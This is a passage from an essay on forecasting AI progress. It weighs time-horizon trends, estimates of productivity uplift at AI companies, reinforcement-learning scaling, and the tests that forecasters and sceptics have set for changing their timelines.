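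Another year of OpenAI's data would do a lot to show whether growth in the agents' 50% horizon is slowing. The horizon was 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026. If it keeps doubling every five months, it will be nearly 12 hours in October 2027. If the doubling time lengthens to eight months, it will be just over 6 hours.

### Uplift that stalls while scores rise

Greenblatt has given the most precise condition of any forecaster for changing his timeline. Anthropic had reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that if this were literally true, Greenblatt's median for the Automated Coder would drop from four years away to about 1.3. By "literally", he means that the company would be as well off with the AI as it would be if its technical staff had no AI but did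 four hours of work in every hour.

He thought this very unlikely and guessed 1.55 instead of 4. His rough formula for how much faster AI progress becomes is

⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓

where *L* is the speed-up of the staff. He assumes that two thirds of progress comes from better methods and one third from more training compute, which faster staff don't affect. The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computing power for experiments. An *L* of 1.55 makes progress about 1.2 times as fast, and an *L* of 4 makes it about 1.75 times as fast.

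The formula can also be used to calculate *L* from an estimated speed-up. In November, the AI Futures Project concluded from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which implies an *L* of about 3.7. If that estimate is right, Greenblatt's condition is nearly met. If the factor is only 1.3, based on a lower figure in METR's report, *L* is about 2 and the condition is still far from met.

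A stall in coding uplift would count against the forecasters. Kokotajlo's August estimates imply that uplift will reach about 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June. If a careful measurement in mid-2027 still found an uplift of 2 while benchmark scores had kept rising, the most natural explanation would be that the scores no longer reflected useful ability. Redwood Research guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if uplift turned out much lower than they expect.

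It is hard to get a measurement that both sides accept. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a poll in which 130 research staff estimated their output with and without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much with AI. But output can quadruple without the company being four times as well off, for instance if staff use AI for low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. Randomised trials are also difficult because many programmers now refuse to work without AI. A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted that the post's author would believe any figure from Anthropic, even months later. The reply was that surveys weren't the only evidence, because one could also talk to employees and use the models.

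### Progress when spending slows

If companies stopped buying training environments for one field but kept training their models on others, the models would keep improving in the neglected field if their ability were general, but not if it were a collection of separately trained skills. Companies could run this experiment cheaply on a small scale. Wiblin suspects they already know more than they publish about how much training on verifiable tasks improves models' performance on other work.

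Reinforcement learning could also require more and more compute for each improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom *How I hope the EA community will respond* quotes, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 would need about a million times its total training compute to improve by as much as one GPT generation through reinforcement learning alone. If companies had relied only on that method, progress should have slowed sharply. It didn't, but that doesn't show Ord was wrong, because companies also trained larger base models.

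Larger base models offer a partial test of general capability, because a bigger model trained on general text should improve at many tasks that nobody bought training environments for. Mythos may be about five times the size of Anthropic's earlier Opus models. On Anthropic's harder open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months, and Wiblin thinks most of the jump came from the switch to Mythos. This is only weak evidence of general capability, because companies train models harder for programming than for anything else. A similar jump in a field that gets little targeted training would be much stronger evidence.

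### Conditions that forecasters have stated

Wiblin says it would be "a really big update" if the AI-run shop and café made a profit and competed successfully with human managers. He would also change his mind if models working on mathematics began to have sudden insights that recast a whole problem, because companies don't train them for that directly. In July he said it would be a big deal if Anthropic's next release showed that progress had sped up again after returning to its earlier pace. METR's heavily redacted November assessment suggests that something like this speedup has happened.

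Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that Cotra summarises as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The threshold is useful because Anthropic wrote it down in advance, but the company controls most of the data needed to judge whether it has been met.

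Most of these conditions would shorten timelines if met. Conditions for lengthening them are rarer and vaguer. The AI Futures Project gives one, saying that if nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then. That condition is unlikely to be met soon, and company researchers' opinions are only indirect evidence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in March, in a comment that Wiblin quotes: "We no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon." If he is right, forecasters have few measurements left that could reassure them, and their views will mostly change when dated predictions fail.

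Several forecasts can be checked soon. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that AI matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research recounts. If this doesn't happen, people who relied on the prediction should change their minds, but Greenblatt will have little reason to, because he expected it to fail. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is a better test of the forecasters' own methods. If 2027 ends without one, the estimates behind that forecast, including METR's, will look too high.

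### Tests that sceptics have set

AI has passed some of the sceptics' clearest tests. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to resist memorisation, and models have now nearly solved the second and third versions, at least with good memory features. Many people also doubted that AI could produce important new mathematics. In July, Wiblin was a little surprised that it hadn't done more, and by the end of November AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. It's unclear whether that proof meets his condition about sudden insight, since we can't tell from a finished proof how the model found it.

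Predictions about what AI would need before it became useful have done less well. In 2025, guests on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast argued that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it was a hundred times more reliable, could keep learning as it worked, or had some other major change in design. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October and thought making them work would take another decade. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had overcome any of the supposed obstacles in the meantime. Sceptics can fairly reply that the agents were doing well-specified programming tasks, while the argument had been about whole jobs.

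When Wiblin reviewed the tests that involve whole jobs, AI hadn't passed them. The shop and the café were both losing money. In the AI Village, a project in which models attempt real tasks together, the models had raised $2,000 for charity and drawn 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of month-long projects in fields such as product management, Claude Fable 5 completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

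Some sceptics reject the measurements themselves. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) argues from benchmark and revenue trends that sceptics can no longer dismiss short timelines as speculation, though it accepts that the trends could break. A comment on the post quotes Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, on how much the chart should change anyone's views: "the proper update is zero". This is consistent only if a flat chart wouldn't have changed his views either. If several years without growth in time horizons would have made AGI seem further off, rapid growth must make it seem at least slightly closer. Witkin could avoid this by arguing that METR's measurements are too flawed to reflect ability at all, but reanalyses that changed the human completion times or the statistical model still found rapid growth.

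Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, objects that an investment bubble or a few narrow but profitable uses could explain the growth in revenue. A breakdown of revenue by type of work would help settle this. If nearly all the growth came from programming, that would fit Bouchard's explanation about as well as the forecasters'. The growth would be harder to explain as a narrow success if customers in many other fields had tried AI on their own work and kept paying for several years.
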